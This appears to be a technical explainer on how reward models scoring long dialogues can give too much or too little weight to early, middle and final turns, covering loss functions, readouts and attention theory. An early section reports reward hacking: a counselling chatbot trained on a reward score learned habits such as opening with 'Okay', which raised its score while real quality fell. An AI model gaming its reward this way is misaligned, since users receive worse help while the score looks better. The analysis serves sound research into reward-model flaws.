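# Positional, recency and final-turn biases in reward models that score long dialogues

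## How a reward model scores a conversation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, usually a prompt with a reply or a whole conversation, and outputs a score for how good it is. Chatbot developers build one because they cannot pay people to grade every reply produced during training. They collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a model to them, and use its scores in place of human grades. The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning because it supplies the reward, except that developers must first train it on preferences.

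Developers then use the score to train the chatbot. In one common method, the chatbot writes several replies to the same conversation, the reward model scores each one, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Anything the reward model wrongly favours therefore becomes more common in the chatbot's replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model's score alone, and the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The score kept rising, but an outside benchmark of counselling quality rose at first and then fell.

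For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers now mostly train on the result of that check instead of a reward model's score. Baldo and colleagues argue that reward models remain valuable for open-ended tasks, and a long supportive conversation is clearly one. If a reward model gave too little weight to the early turns of such a conversation, chatbots trained on its scores would learn to neglect those turns too.

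### From messages to one number

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a sender, but a language model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat template is the fixed pattern that turns the list into the sequence. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the template for Google's Gemma models, which places each message, in order, between a marker that opens the user's or model's turn and a marker that closes it.

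After this step, "turn 1" is only a stretch of tokens near the start, set off by markers. (A turn here means one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The history is everything before the last assistant reply, including the user's latest message.) The network computes a vector, called the hidden state, at every token. In a scalar reward model, a small linear layer converts one of these vectors, normally the one at the last token, into the score. Language-model judges, the other common kind of automatic evaluator, write a verdict or a rating as text.

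### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

People find it easier to choose between two replies than to give one an absolute score, so the training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains two replies or two conversations, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). Baldo and colleagues had about 30,000 such items, with preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations.

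To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i above zero and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Now write each strength as an exponential, p_i = e^(r_i), so that the score r_i may take any value. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

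P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen reply a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

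The formula uses only the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.9 means little without another score to compare it with. Anything that a shared history adds equally to both scores also cancels out. The loss does not account for why the annotator chose a reply, so the model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected replies, whether or not the annotator cared about that feature.

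Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs, but this is a blunt test. The counselling reward model ranked 78.5% of its test pairs correctly, which doesn't show how many of those pairs someone could have ranked without reading the conversation history.

### Two tasks under one name

"Scoring a conversation" can mean two things. One is scoring the last reply given the history. In the main experiments, the counselling model scored replies this way after the chatbot received a conversation with a patient and wrote the next reply.

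The other approach is to score the conversation as a whole. The two candidates may diverge at turn 2 and have little in common by turn 8. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained on preferences between complete conversations, because preferences over single turns are a poor guide when a dialogue has a long-term goal, such as teaching a student a topic. Li and colleagues say that judging a whole conversation requires assessing coherence, consistency and effective use of earlier context, as well as the quality of each reply. *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset for dialogues with images, treats the two tasks separately, as "local" and "global" evaluation.

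Whether heavy reliance on the last reply is a bias depends on the task. When the conversations being compared are identical up to the last reply, that reply should largely determine the verdict, and the model is biased only if it fails to respond to earlier content that should change the verdict. When the model scores the whole conversation, the last reply should get no extra weight for coming last, and a contradiction in turn 3 should still lower the score even if turn 8 is graceful.

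The two tasks overlap in practice, partly because the same architecture serves both. Li and colleagues added pairs of whole conversations to their training data, then used the resulting model for the last-reply task, choosing among up to eight candidate replies at each of three turns. In a further run, Baldo and colleagues used scores for single replies to reward a whole exchange. Their chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, the reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the mean of the scores became the reward. Averaging weights every turn equally, but it does not make the score a judgement of the whole conversation. If each score ignores the earlier turns, a contradiction between the first reply and the fourth does not lower the reward.

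In that run, the history included the chatbot's own replies, so the reward model could have given lower scores to repeated habits. The chatbot still exploited the reward model much as before, with some of the same habits, such as asking several questions in one reply. This result comes from a reward model scoring dialogues, but it is only weak evidence on the main question, because nobody tested separately whether the earlier replies affected the score.

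An evaluator can set a language-model judge's task in its instructions. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes two prompts for the same judge. The first supplies only the user's latest message and the reply, so the judge cannot take the history into account. The second supplies the conversation so far, and the judge has to assess, among other things, whether the reply is consistent with it. A scalar reward model normally gets no such instruction and has to learn from its training pairs how much the history matters.

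### An invented example: the nut allergy

In this invented example, a user tells an assistant about a nut allergy in turn 1, discusses other things in turns 2 to 7, and asks in turn 8 for a snack to make that evening. Reply A is charming but suggests a snack that contains almonds, while reply B is plainly written and suggests a safe one. A reward model scores A at 1.9 and B at 1.4.

A scores 0.5 higher than B, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 62% probability that a judge would prefer A. An annotator who remembered turn 1 would choose B. If this pair had been in the training data with B as the chosen reply, its loss would have been 0.97.

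Real assistants do write replies like A. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations of up to ten turns, includes a test item in which a user looking for an Italian restaurant in Chicago mentions in passing that his girlfriend has nut allergies. In his last message, he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes an assistant with a memory system that correctly recalled a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, and a moment later offered a macaron recipe made with almond flour. Both cases concern language models that write replies, so they show what a reward model will have to score but not how well it would do so.

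Judging such replies is hard too. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues asked language-model judges to evaluate the final reply given the raw conversation, the judges matched experienced human raters 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when a person had first written a yes-or-no question that could be answered from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. The judges could evidently spot nuts in a recipe once they no longer had to work out that nuts mattered. The test was harsh because the benchmark kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models of 2024 had failed. It also measured judges that write verdicts, not scalar reward models.

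The invented scores alone are not enough to identify what went wrong. If deleting the allergy from turn 1 leaves the margin at 0.5, the allergy had no influence on the choice. If the deletion raises the margin to 1.5, the allergy counted against the almonds by a full point, but charm outweighed it. The verdict would still be bad, but the model would be responding to turn 1. The model might also fail to connect almonds with a nut allergy at all. In that case, moving the allergy into the final message would not help, and the fault would have nothing to do with position.

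### Positional, recency and final-turn bias

A reward model has a positional bias if the same content affects the score more or less depending only on where it appears. We can test for this by moving the sentence about the allergy from turn 1 to turn 4 or turn 7, without rewording it, and checking whether the margin between A and B changes. The model has a recency bias if later placements count for more, and a primacy bias if the earliest placement does. When content in the middle counts for less than content at either end, researchers call it "lost in the middle".

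The comparison is fair only if a message's position should make no difference to the score. If a user writes in turn 5 that the allergy test came back negative, the facts have changed, and a good model should give that message precedence over earlier ones. *MultiChallenge* avoids such changes in its items on keeping to instructions, where no later message contradicts the rule the user sets in turn 1.

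Positional bias varies across language models in general. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier findings that some models favour the start of the input and others strongly favour the end, and that the pattern changes with length and task. One model can also favour both ends at once. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) attributes the bias towards the start and the bias towards the end to different features of the attention mechanism.

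Final-turn bias means scoring the last reply nearly on its own when earlier turns should change the verdict. For a history h, write the margin as

m(h) = r(h, A) − r(h, B).

A model with a complete final-turn bias gives nearly the same margin m(h) for every history, whether or not it mentions the allergy. The raw scores may still change. A long, friendly history could raise the scores of A and B by 0.3 each without changing the margin between them, so a test has to measure the margin as well as the raw scores.

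Recency bias and final-turn bias can occur separately. A model could weigh turn 7 heavily and turn 1 hardly at all, which is recency bias without final-turn bias. It could also have a final-turn bias that neglects turns 1 to 7 equally, and moving the allergy among those turns would not reveal it.

Much of the literature on "position bias" concerns the order in which language-model judges see candidate answers, rather than position within a dialogue. A judge that sees two answers in one prompt tends to favour either the first or the second because of its position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found this bias in every judge tested, and most favoured the first answer. The bias has shrunk in the strongest models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders and measured how far one slot's win rate differed from 0.5. The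 difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one slot won about 69% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges kept their verdict after the answers were swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons.

A scalar reward model that scores A and B in separate passes cannot have a position bias between them, because it never has both in its input. A related effect appears when the options are inside the text it scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer among the listed options of multiple-choice questions and found deviations of 2 to 28% across answer positions in five scalar reward models. Position can therefore affect a scalar reward model's scores, at least on short question-and-answer inputs. The experiment did not test whether a remark in turn 1 of a long dialogue loses its effect on the score.

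Papers use these terms differently. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests audio models as safety judges, uses "position bias" to mean bias related to the turn in which a fault appears, the sense that matters for long dialogues. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), "recency bias" is a preference for answers labeled 2025 over answers labeled 1950, regardless of their position.

A bias towards the last reply could enter a scalar reward model at four places. The readout computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the sequence. Attention determines how much of the first turn reaches that hidden state. The training pairs may rarely include cases where the first turn changes the right answer. The annotators who labelled the pairs may also have skimmed the early turns.

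## Reading the score from the final token

A scalar reward model turns a conversation into a score in four steps.

1. It runs the language model over all n tokens, which produces a hidden state at every token in every layer.
2. It finds the last token that belongs to the conversation.
3. It takes the top-layer hidden state at that token, a vector h_n. This vector has 2,560 entries in the four-billion-parameter reward model that Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built in *You Only Judge Once*.
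4. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

r = w · h_n + b.

The constant b cancels out of the margin, so for two candidate replies A and B,

r_A − r_B = w · (h_A − h_B),

where h_A and h_B are the hidden states at the end of the two conversations. The model can therefore prefer A only if the two conversations leave different vectors at their final tokens.

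Step 2 depends on how the conversations are padded. Software processes conversations in batches whose rows must all be the same length, so it fills the short rows with meaningless padding tokens. Padding on the left puts the last real token in the last position of every row, while padding on the right means the code must look up where the real text ends. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, tried both on reward models built from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. The choice hardly mattered on test pairs from the datasets used in training, but left padding did clearly worse on two other preference datasets. They suspect that right padding is closer to how LLaMA was originally trained.

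Rows can also be too long. Cheng and colleagues capped inputs at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and cut the excess from the left to keep the reply as complete as possible. Cutting from the right gave the worst accuracy on their main test sets, presumably because it removes the end of the reply. But cutting from the left removes the oldest turns. In the nut-allergy example, turn 1 would be cut first, and the reward model would score the almond snack without seeing the allergy. The result would look like a severe final-turn bias, although neither the readout nor attention would have caused it. Anyone testing a reward model on long dialogues should check its length limit first. Limits have grown since 2023, and Yang and colleagues trained with up to 24,576 tokens.

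### How earlier turns reach the final token

In a chat template, the last token is often the marker that closes the assistant's turn. This marker is the same in every conversation, so its input vector contains no information about what anyone wrote. Any information about the conversation in h_n must come through attention, the mechanism by which the hidden state at one token takes in information from other tokens. Most reward models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's hidden state can draw on the whole conversation.

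The model computes the score from the last token's hidden state alone, so earlier turns can affect the score only by changing that state. The allergy in turn 1 can reach the final marker in two ways. The marker can attend to turn 1 directly. Alternatively, the word "almonds" in reply A can attend to turn 1 in a lower layer, so that its hidden state comes to represent an unsafe ingredient, and the marker can then attend to "almonds" in a higher layer. Turn 1 can therefore change the score even if the marker attends only to the last reply. How much information arrives by either route depends on how attention distributes influence over positions.

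Information about the allergy could reach the final hidden state h_n and still have no effect on the score, because the score depends only on the component of h_n along w.

### What averaging would change

The usual alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states at all tokens and computes the score from the average. This does very little to correct neglect of the history when comparing two final replies, even though the hidden states from turn 1 now enter the readout directly.

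Suppose the shared history occupies tokens 1 to m, and both replies have the same length, so that each conversation has n tokens. Under causal attention, the hidden states in the history cannot depend on the reply that comes later. They are identical for A and B, and they cancel:

r_A − r_B = (1/n) · Σ w · (h_j^A − h_j^B), summed over the reply tokens j = m+1, …, n.

Turn 1 can now affect the choice only if the reply's tokens attend to it, directly or through other tokens. The same is true when the score is read from the last token. If the replies differ in length, the subtraction leaves a little of the history's contribution, which acts as a bonus or penalty for length regardless of whether either reply suits the user.

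Mean pooling also dilutes the reply. After 6,000 tokens of history, a 300-token reply supplies less than 5% of the positions in the average. Training can compensate with larger weights, but weights that suit a short conversation would not suit a long one.

If two whole conversations are compared and they diverge at turn 2, the hidden states from turns 2 to 7 also differ and stay in the sum. Averaging then gives the middle of the conversation a direct effect on the margin, which it lacks when the score is read from the last token.

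### A bound on each token's influence

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, compare the two readouts mathematically. Their theorem limits how much the readout vector can change when someone slightly changes the input vector of token i. Write v_i for that input vector, y_j for the normalised top-layer hidden state at token j, and ȳ for the mean of all the y_j. Then

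last token: ‖∂y_n/∂v_i‖ ≤ K · A_{n,i}

mean pooling: ‖∂ȳ/∂v_i‖ ≤ (K/n) · Σ_j A_{j,i}.

Each left-hand side is the largest change in the readout vector per unit change in v_i. The constant K depends on the network's depth and weights and is the same in both lines. The matrix A combines the attention of all layers, so A_{j,i} is roughly the share of token j's final hidden state that comes from token i. Each row of A sums to 1, and A_{j,i} is zero when i comes after j. The bound for the last token uses a single entry of A, while the bound for mean pooling uses all of column i. For a scalar reward model, multiplying either bound by the length of w gives a limit on the change in the score.

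In the proof, influence from token i either stays at the same position at each layer, through the residual connection that carries a hidden state forward, or moves to a later token through attention. Ding and colleagues bound each step using the attention weight, multiply the bounds along each path from token i to the readout, and add the products over all paths. Matrix multiplication computes this sum, so A is a product of matrices, one per layer.

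Ding and colleagues conclude that mean pooling better preserves the influence of early tokens, because a single entry of A can shrink quickly with depth. A small invented model shows why this conclusion does not follow from the bounds. Each of its three tokens attends equally to itself and to every earlier token, and the attention and residual paths have equal weight. The table gives the factor that multiplies K in each bound.

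| Layers | Readout | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last token | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | mean | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 12 | last token | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 | mean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With one layer, the last-token readout gives more weight to later tokens. After twelve layers, nearly all the weight is on the first token under both readouts, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and every layer moves more weight towards the start. Ding and colleagues cite a limit of this kind, in which the last token retains influence only from token 1, as evidence against last-token readouts. But in that limit every row of A becomes the same, so the column sums for tokens 2 and 3 vanish too, which if anything predicts an extreme primacy bias.

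Real attention weights are far less uniform, and they determine the direction of a real model's positional bias. Both of the theorem's results are upper bounds, so comparing them cannot show which readout is more sensitive. A low bound rules out a large influence, but a high bound does not guarantee any influence. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed, but changing "nut allergy" to "no allergies" in turn 1 would change them.

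### Claims of recency bias in text embeddings

The idea that a last-token readout causes recency bias draws heavily on research into text embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a text so that, for example, a search engine can compare a query with documents. This evidence concerns language models in general, not reward models.

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Embed*, warned that the embedding at the last token may suffer from recency bias. With causal attention and their final training data, mean pooling averaged 71.38 over 56 tasks, against 70.85 for the end-of-sequence token. They offered recency bias as a possible reason for the difference, but they never moved content within a text to test it. The explanation also fits less well with their retrieval results when every token could attend in both directions, because the end-of-sequence token then scored slightly higher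 than mean pooling, at 62.13 against 61.81.

In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reduce recency bias more directly. They use a small second model to compress the text into one extra token, which they place before the text. The embedding then concatenates the hidden states of this extra token and the final token. To test for recency bias, they appended irrelevant text to the input. An ordinary last-token model lost 6.15 points on average over 30 tasks, and their model lost 4.90. On retrieval tasks, the losses were 5.42 and 3.25 points, respectively.

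The last-token model's performance clearly fell more. But Lin and colleagues did not put the same irrelevant text at the start or in the middle, so the model could be sensitive to distraction anywhere in the text, not especially at the end. Their training texts were also at most 512 tokens long. Studies disagree on which readout is better. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mean pooling did worse than last-token pooling under causal attention, while Lee and colleagues found the opposite.

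Ding and colleagues report the largest gaps. On a task of retrieving counterarguments, Mistral-7B scored 45.66 with mean pooling and 10.66 with the last token. On a task of finding evidence for scientific claims, the scores were 42.10 and 0.35. But these models had not been trained to produce embeddings. The hidden state at their last token had been trained to predict the next word, which does little to make it summarise the text. Training a reward model adapts that hidden state to support a score, so failures this severe should not carry over.

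Ding and colleagues also tested long documents, with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. To help the last-token readout, they added a prompt that asked for the meaning of the text in one word. With Gemma2-9B, the last-token readout still did worse than plain averaging on three of four tasks and better on the fourth. This is a reason to worry about last-token readouts on long inputs, but again only for models not trained for the task.

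Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, trained the readout and got a different result. Rastogi's models read a text and choose among fixed answers to questions about it, such as how helpful a reply is on a five-point scale. Some of the training data consists of human ratings of assistants' replies, so the task is close to reward modelling. The model forms one vector for the question and one for each possible answer, then picks the answer whose vector is most similar to the question's. Rastogi tried both last-token and mean pooling for each vector.

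With causal attention, using the last token for both worked slightly better than the other combinations. It scored 82.0% on the 15 datasets used in training and 78.0% on five others, compared with 81.7–81.8% and 76.2–76.8%. These results show no sign of a penalty for reading the last token. However, they can't rule one out for dialogues, because the question and answers came after the text and Rastogi pooled only over them. Even with mean pooling, the text could affect the answer only through attention.

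### Pooling tests in reward models

Two studies compared readouts in reward models themselves. Cheng and colleagues trained on human judgements of which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, with four readouts:

- the last token of the input;
- an end-of-sequence token added after it;
- the average over all tokens;
- max pooling, which takes the largest value of each entry over all tokens.

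The last input token gave the highest accuracy throughout training, and max pooling gave the lowest. Surprisingly, the added end-of-sequence token did clearly worse than the token just before it, even though it could attend to the same text and one more token. Cheng and colleagues point out that LLaMA's original training did not include this token, and they suggest that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were too few to teach the model to use it. A token that can attend to the whole input therefore gives a good score only if the model has learned to gather the relevant information there. End-of-turn markers appear constantly in the training of today's chat models, so this problem probably affects them less.

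Yang and colleagues tested a more recent model on questions about images and videos. Their reward model scores several replies in one pass. It joins them into a single input, with separator tokens between them, and a small two-layer network converts the hidden state at the end of each reply into a score. Later replies can attend to earlier ones, which makes answer-order bias possible again, so Yang and colleagues shuffle the replies during training to prevent it.

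Reading the last token of each reply gave an average accuracy of 64.8% over six benchmarks, against 64.6% for mean pooling, a difference too small to matter. Versions that combined the hidden states at the first and last tokens of a reply scored 62.7–63.4%. The first token may have added little because, under causal attention, its hidden state contains no information about the rest of the reply. Replacing the two-layer network with a linear layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

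Neither study used long dialogues. Inputs in the first were at most 512 tokens long, and images and video took up much of the longer inputs in the second. Both also measured overall accuracy, which is weak evidence about the effect of position. A proper test would be to train two reward models that differ only in their readout, move the allergy from turn to turn, and compare how the models' margins change, but none of these studies did this.

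### Readouts that use more than one position

A readout can cover several tokens without averaging the whole text. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating the questions that reviewers ask about research papers, uses a reward model that reads the last 50 output tokens. A small trainable transformer combines their hidden states and produces the score. The project tested this model on experts' judgements of such questions, not on dialogues. In a dialogue ending with a 300-token reply, the readout would cover only the last sixth of that reply, or two or three sentences. Information from turn 1 would still have to reach those tokens through attention in the underlying language model.

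*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) gives the readout direct access to the start of the input. The method is meant to make chatbots follow the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. An ordinary reward model processes these instructions as part of one long sequence. SyRuP's reward head, a small network on top of a frozen language model, keeps them in a separate memory.

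1. The language model computes hidden states H_s for the system prompt and H_c for the user's message and the reply so far.
2. Three learned matrices turn these into queries Q = H_c W_Q, keys K = H_s W_K and values V = H_s W_V.
3. Each position in the conversation looks up the relevant parts of the system prompt by cross-attention, which is attention from one text to another: A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, where d is the size of a hidden state.
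4. A two-layer network combines each row of H_c with the matching row of A.
5. The head takes the resulting vector at the most recent position and uses it to score each candidate for the next token.

The head still reads from the most recent position, but only after that position has attended directly to the system prompt. The softmax in step 3 divides attention among the system prompt's tokens alone, so a longer conversation doesn't reduce the attention they receive.

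For training, Kim and colleagues average the token scores over a whole reply and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to about 65,000 preference pairs. A similar head could store turn 1 of the nut-allergy conversation as its memory. But it is hard to know in advance that turn 1 will matter, because a user can mention an allergy anywhere, whereas a system prompt has a fixed place and role.

Kim and colleagues used the head's scores to steer a chatbot's choice of words and evaluated its replies. They did not report how accurately the head ranks preference pairs. On a benchmark of varied system prompts, a language-model judge rated the replies from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.25 to 3.95 for a small Qwen model and from 3.91 to 4.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the gain may come from another component of the method, which favours words that the system prompt makes more likely. They also ran a rule-following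 benchmark that includes multi-turn conversations, but again they evaluated the chatbot's replies and did not test how the head scores finished dialogues.

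## How attention weights early, middle and late turns

Attention determines how much of each earlier turn reaches the last token, from which a scalar reward model computes its score. Theory and measurement suggest that the start and end of a text have more influence than the middle, so influence does not simply fade with distance from the last token. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models in general, but it is relevant here because developers build reward models from language models, and the attention patterns carry over.

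### Masks, residual connections and positional encodings

In each layer, attention computes three vectors from every token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query of token i with the key of each token j, which gives a raw score s_ij. The softmax function turns these raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

A_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik).

Token i then receives the average of the values, weighted by A_ij. Three other parts of the network affect which positions gain influence.

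- **The causal mask** removes every token after i from the sum, so token 1 can attend only to itself.
- **The residual connection** adds the output of attention to the hidden state that was already there, so each token keeps some of its own content from layer to layer.
- **The positional encoding** makes the raw scores depend on distance. ALiBi does this by subtracting m(i − j) from s_ij, where m is a fixed slope, so more distant tokens get less weight. RoPE, which the Qwen models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The raw score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, and tends to fall with distance.

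### Following influence through the layers

The weights in one layer show little about a deep network, because by the second layer each hidden state is already a mixture of several tokens. Attention rollout is a way of tracking the mixture. For each layer t, it combines the residual path and the attention path in one matrix,

R(t) = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A(t),

where I is the identity matrix, A(t) holds the attention weights and λ_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the update that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices for all T layers gives

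P = R(T) R(T−1) … R(1).

The entry P_ij estimates how much of token i's final hidden state comes from input token j. The last row of P therefore gives the influence of every input position on the position that a scalar reward model reads. (The bound on token influence in the previous section used a product of this kind.)

Take four tokens and two layers, and suppose that each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. With λ = 1 there is no residual path. In the second layer, token 4 takes a quarter of its new state from each of the four tokens. After the first layer, token 1's state is still entirely token 1, but token 1 also makes up half of token 2's state, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's. Its total influence is

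¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52.

Token 4 appears only in its own state, so its influence is ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06. Token 1 has more routes to the final state, which creates a primacy bias even though no token gives early tokens extra weight in either layer.

With λ = 0.5, the product becomes R² = (I + 2A + A²)/4. Token 4's influence is now (1 + 0.5 + 0.06)/4 = 0.39, because half of its state passes straight through each layer. Token 1's is 0.26, and the profile is U-shaped. The table shows three more cases.

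| Layers | λ | Attention within a layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | uniform | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | uniform | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.5 | uniform | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.1 | uniform | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | halves with each step back | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The last case imitates ALiBi with a steep slope, and its attention simply increases towards the most recent turns. Whether a model favours the beginning, the end or both therefore depends on quantities that have to be measured.

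### Collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the primacy in the first row of the table grows without limit as layers are added. They treat the mask as a network of one-way links between tokens and follow every path along which information can travel. Token 1 can reach every other token. Softmax never sets a permitted weight to exactly zero, so none of its paths ever closes. If the weight matrices stay within certain bounds, then for every token j after the first

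influence of token j after t layers ≤ C (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero with every layer, and faster for later tokens, so in the limit all influence belongs to token 1.

Other masks only partly change the result. Some models use a sliding window, which limits each token to attending to a fixed number of preceding tokens. A narrow window slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If every token can attend to the first K tokens, those K tokens end up sharing the influence. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the collapse. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the decay with distance within each layer and the build-up of early tokens' influence across layers.

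The scores of real reward models depend on more than the first token of the chat template, although the theorem, taken literally, implies that a deep model's score would depend only on that token. The main reason for the discrepancy is that the theorem leaves out the residual connection. Wu and colleagues listed the discrepancy as an open problem.

### Three opposing forces

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) put the residual connection back, using the matrix R above. They proved how each part of the network moves the last row of P, provided that later tokens' attention is, on the whole, shifted towards later positions. They found only tiny violations of this condition in real models.

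The causal mask moves influence towards the start with every added layer. A stronger residual path (a smaller λ) and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens both move it towards the end. A U-shape can appear when these effects roughly balance, but Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that every network must have one.

They also analyzed infinite depth, where the outcome depends on the total mixing, the sum of λ_t over all layers. If this sum is infinite, all influence still collapses onto the first token. If it is finite, every token keeps some influence over its own final state. Total mixing also explains the finite-depth results in the table. Twelve layers with λ = 0.5 have a total mixing of 6, and token 1 ends up with 92% of the influence. Twelve layers with λ = 0.1 have a total of 1.2, and their profile is close to that of two layers with λ = 0.5, whose total is 1.

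To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues needed a value of λ for each layer of a real model. They got it from the sizes of the vectors involved:

λ_t = (‖X_t‖ + ‖Attn_t‖ − ‖X_(t−1)‖) / (2‖X_t‖),

where X_(t−1) and X_t are the hidden states before and after the attention update and Attn_t is the update itself. They then computed the last row of P and compared it with measured influence, which is how strongly the probability of the model's predicted next word responds to a small change in each input token. The comparison covered ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, making 30 settings.

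Each comparison is scored by the average distance influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The mean distance was 0.62 for attention without a residual path, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured λ values. The predictions with measured λ values worked for the ALiBi models even though the researchers had removed everything that depended on the text's content. The researchers also rescaled the attention path in six models, and the rollout correctly predicted the direction of change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

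The attention-only prediction puts nearly all influence on the first token, so its distance from the measured profile, 0.62, is roughly the average position of the measured influence. That average was about 60% of the way through the text, so the later half had somewhat more influence than the earlier half.

This is good evidence that architecture shapes influence in language models, but weaker evidence about long dialogues. The main tests used texts of 256 tokens, shorter than many single replies, and some further tests used 2,048. Text can also influence a prediction without the model using its information correctly, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and task failures to future work.

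### The shape before training

The λ values came from trained models, so the U-shape could still be learned. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studied networks with random weights instead. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to uniform, as in the four-token example. Chowdhury derived a formula for each token's influence in this case, at any depth and input length, then measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The result was U-shaped and matched the formula closely. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random.

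The middle of the text still had little influence after training on ordinary text. Influence at the peak was about 100 times that at the lowest point before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training also spread the final token's influence over roughly the last 10–15% of the text and added sharp spikes at some positions. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the spikes appeared where the excerpts met, and influence followed a smaller U-shape within each excerpt. Turn markers in a chat template might have a similar effect and favour the start and end of every turn, but the experiment didn't include dialogues.

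Chowdhury calls the U-shape structurally inevitable in deep models of this kind. That claim is too strong for trained models, because the comparison of trained and untrained weights covers only one small model, and a steep enough positional encoding removes the left side of the U. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude more cautiously that causal masking can strengthen early positions and residual paths can strengthen the end, but neither alone forces a U-shape.

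We can also apply Chowdhury's formula to a conversation. For eight turns of equal length in an untrained network with twelve layers and λ = 0.1, the formula gives the following shares of influence on the last hidden state.

| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 28% |

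A single token accounts for the entire right-hand side of the U. In a scalar reward model, that token is often the closing marker, in which case its 28% share carries no information about what anyone wrote. Among the tokens with content, this network has only a primacy bias, and turn 8 has the least influence.

A preference for the last reply must therefore come from the positional encoding or from attention patterns learned in training, such as the spread of attention over the last 10–15% of the text. In a 6,300-token conversation, that stretch is 630 to 945 tokens long, which would be enough for a 300-token reply, the user's latest message and perhaps part of turn 7.

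### Lost in the middle, then and now

The practical effect of this pattern, called "lost in the middle", has been known since 2023. Chowdhury recounts that researchers gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was high when the document came first or last and fell when it was in the middle, with severe drops for GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model.

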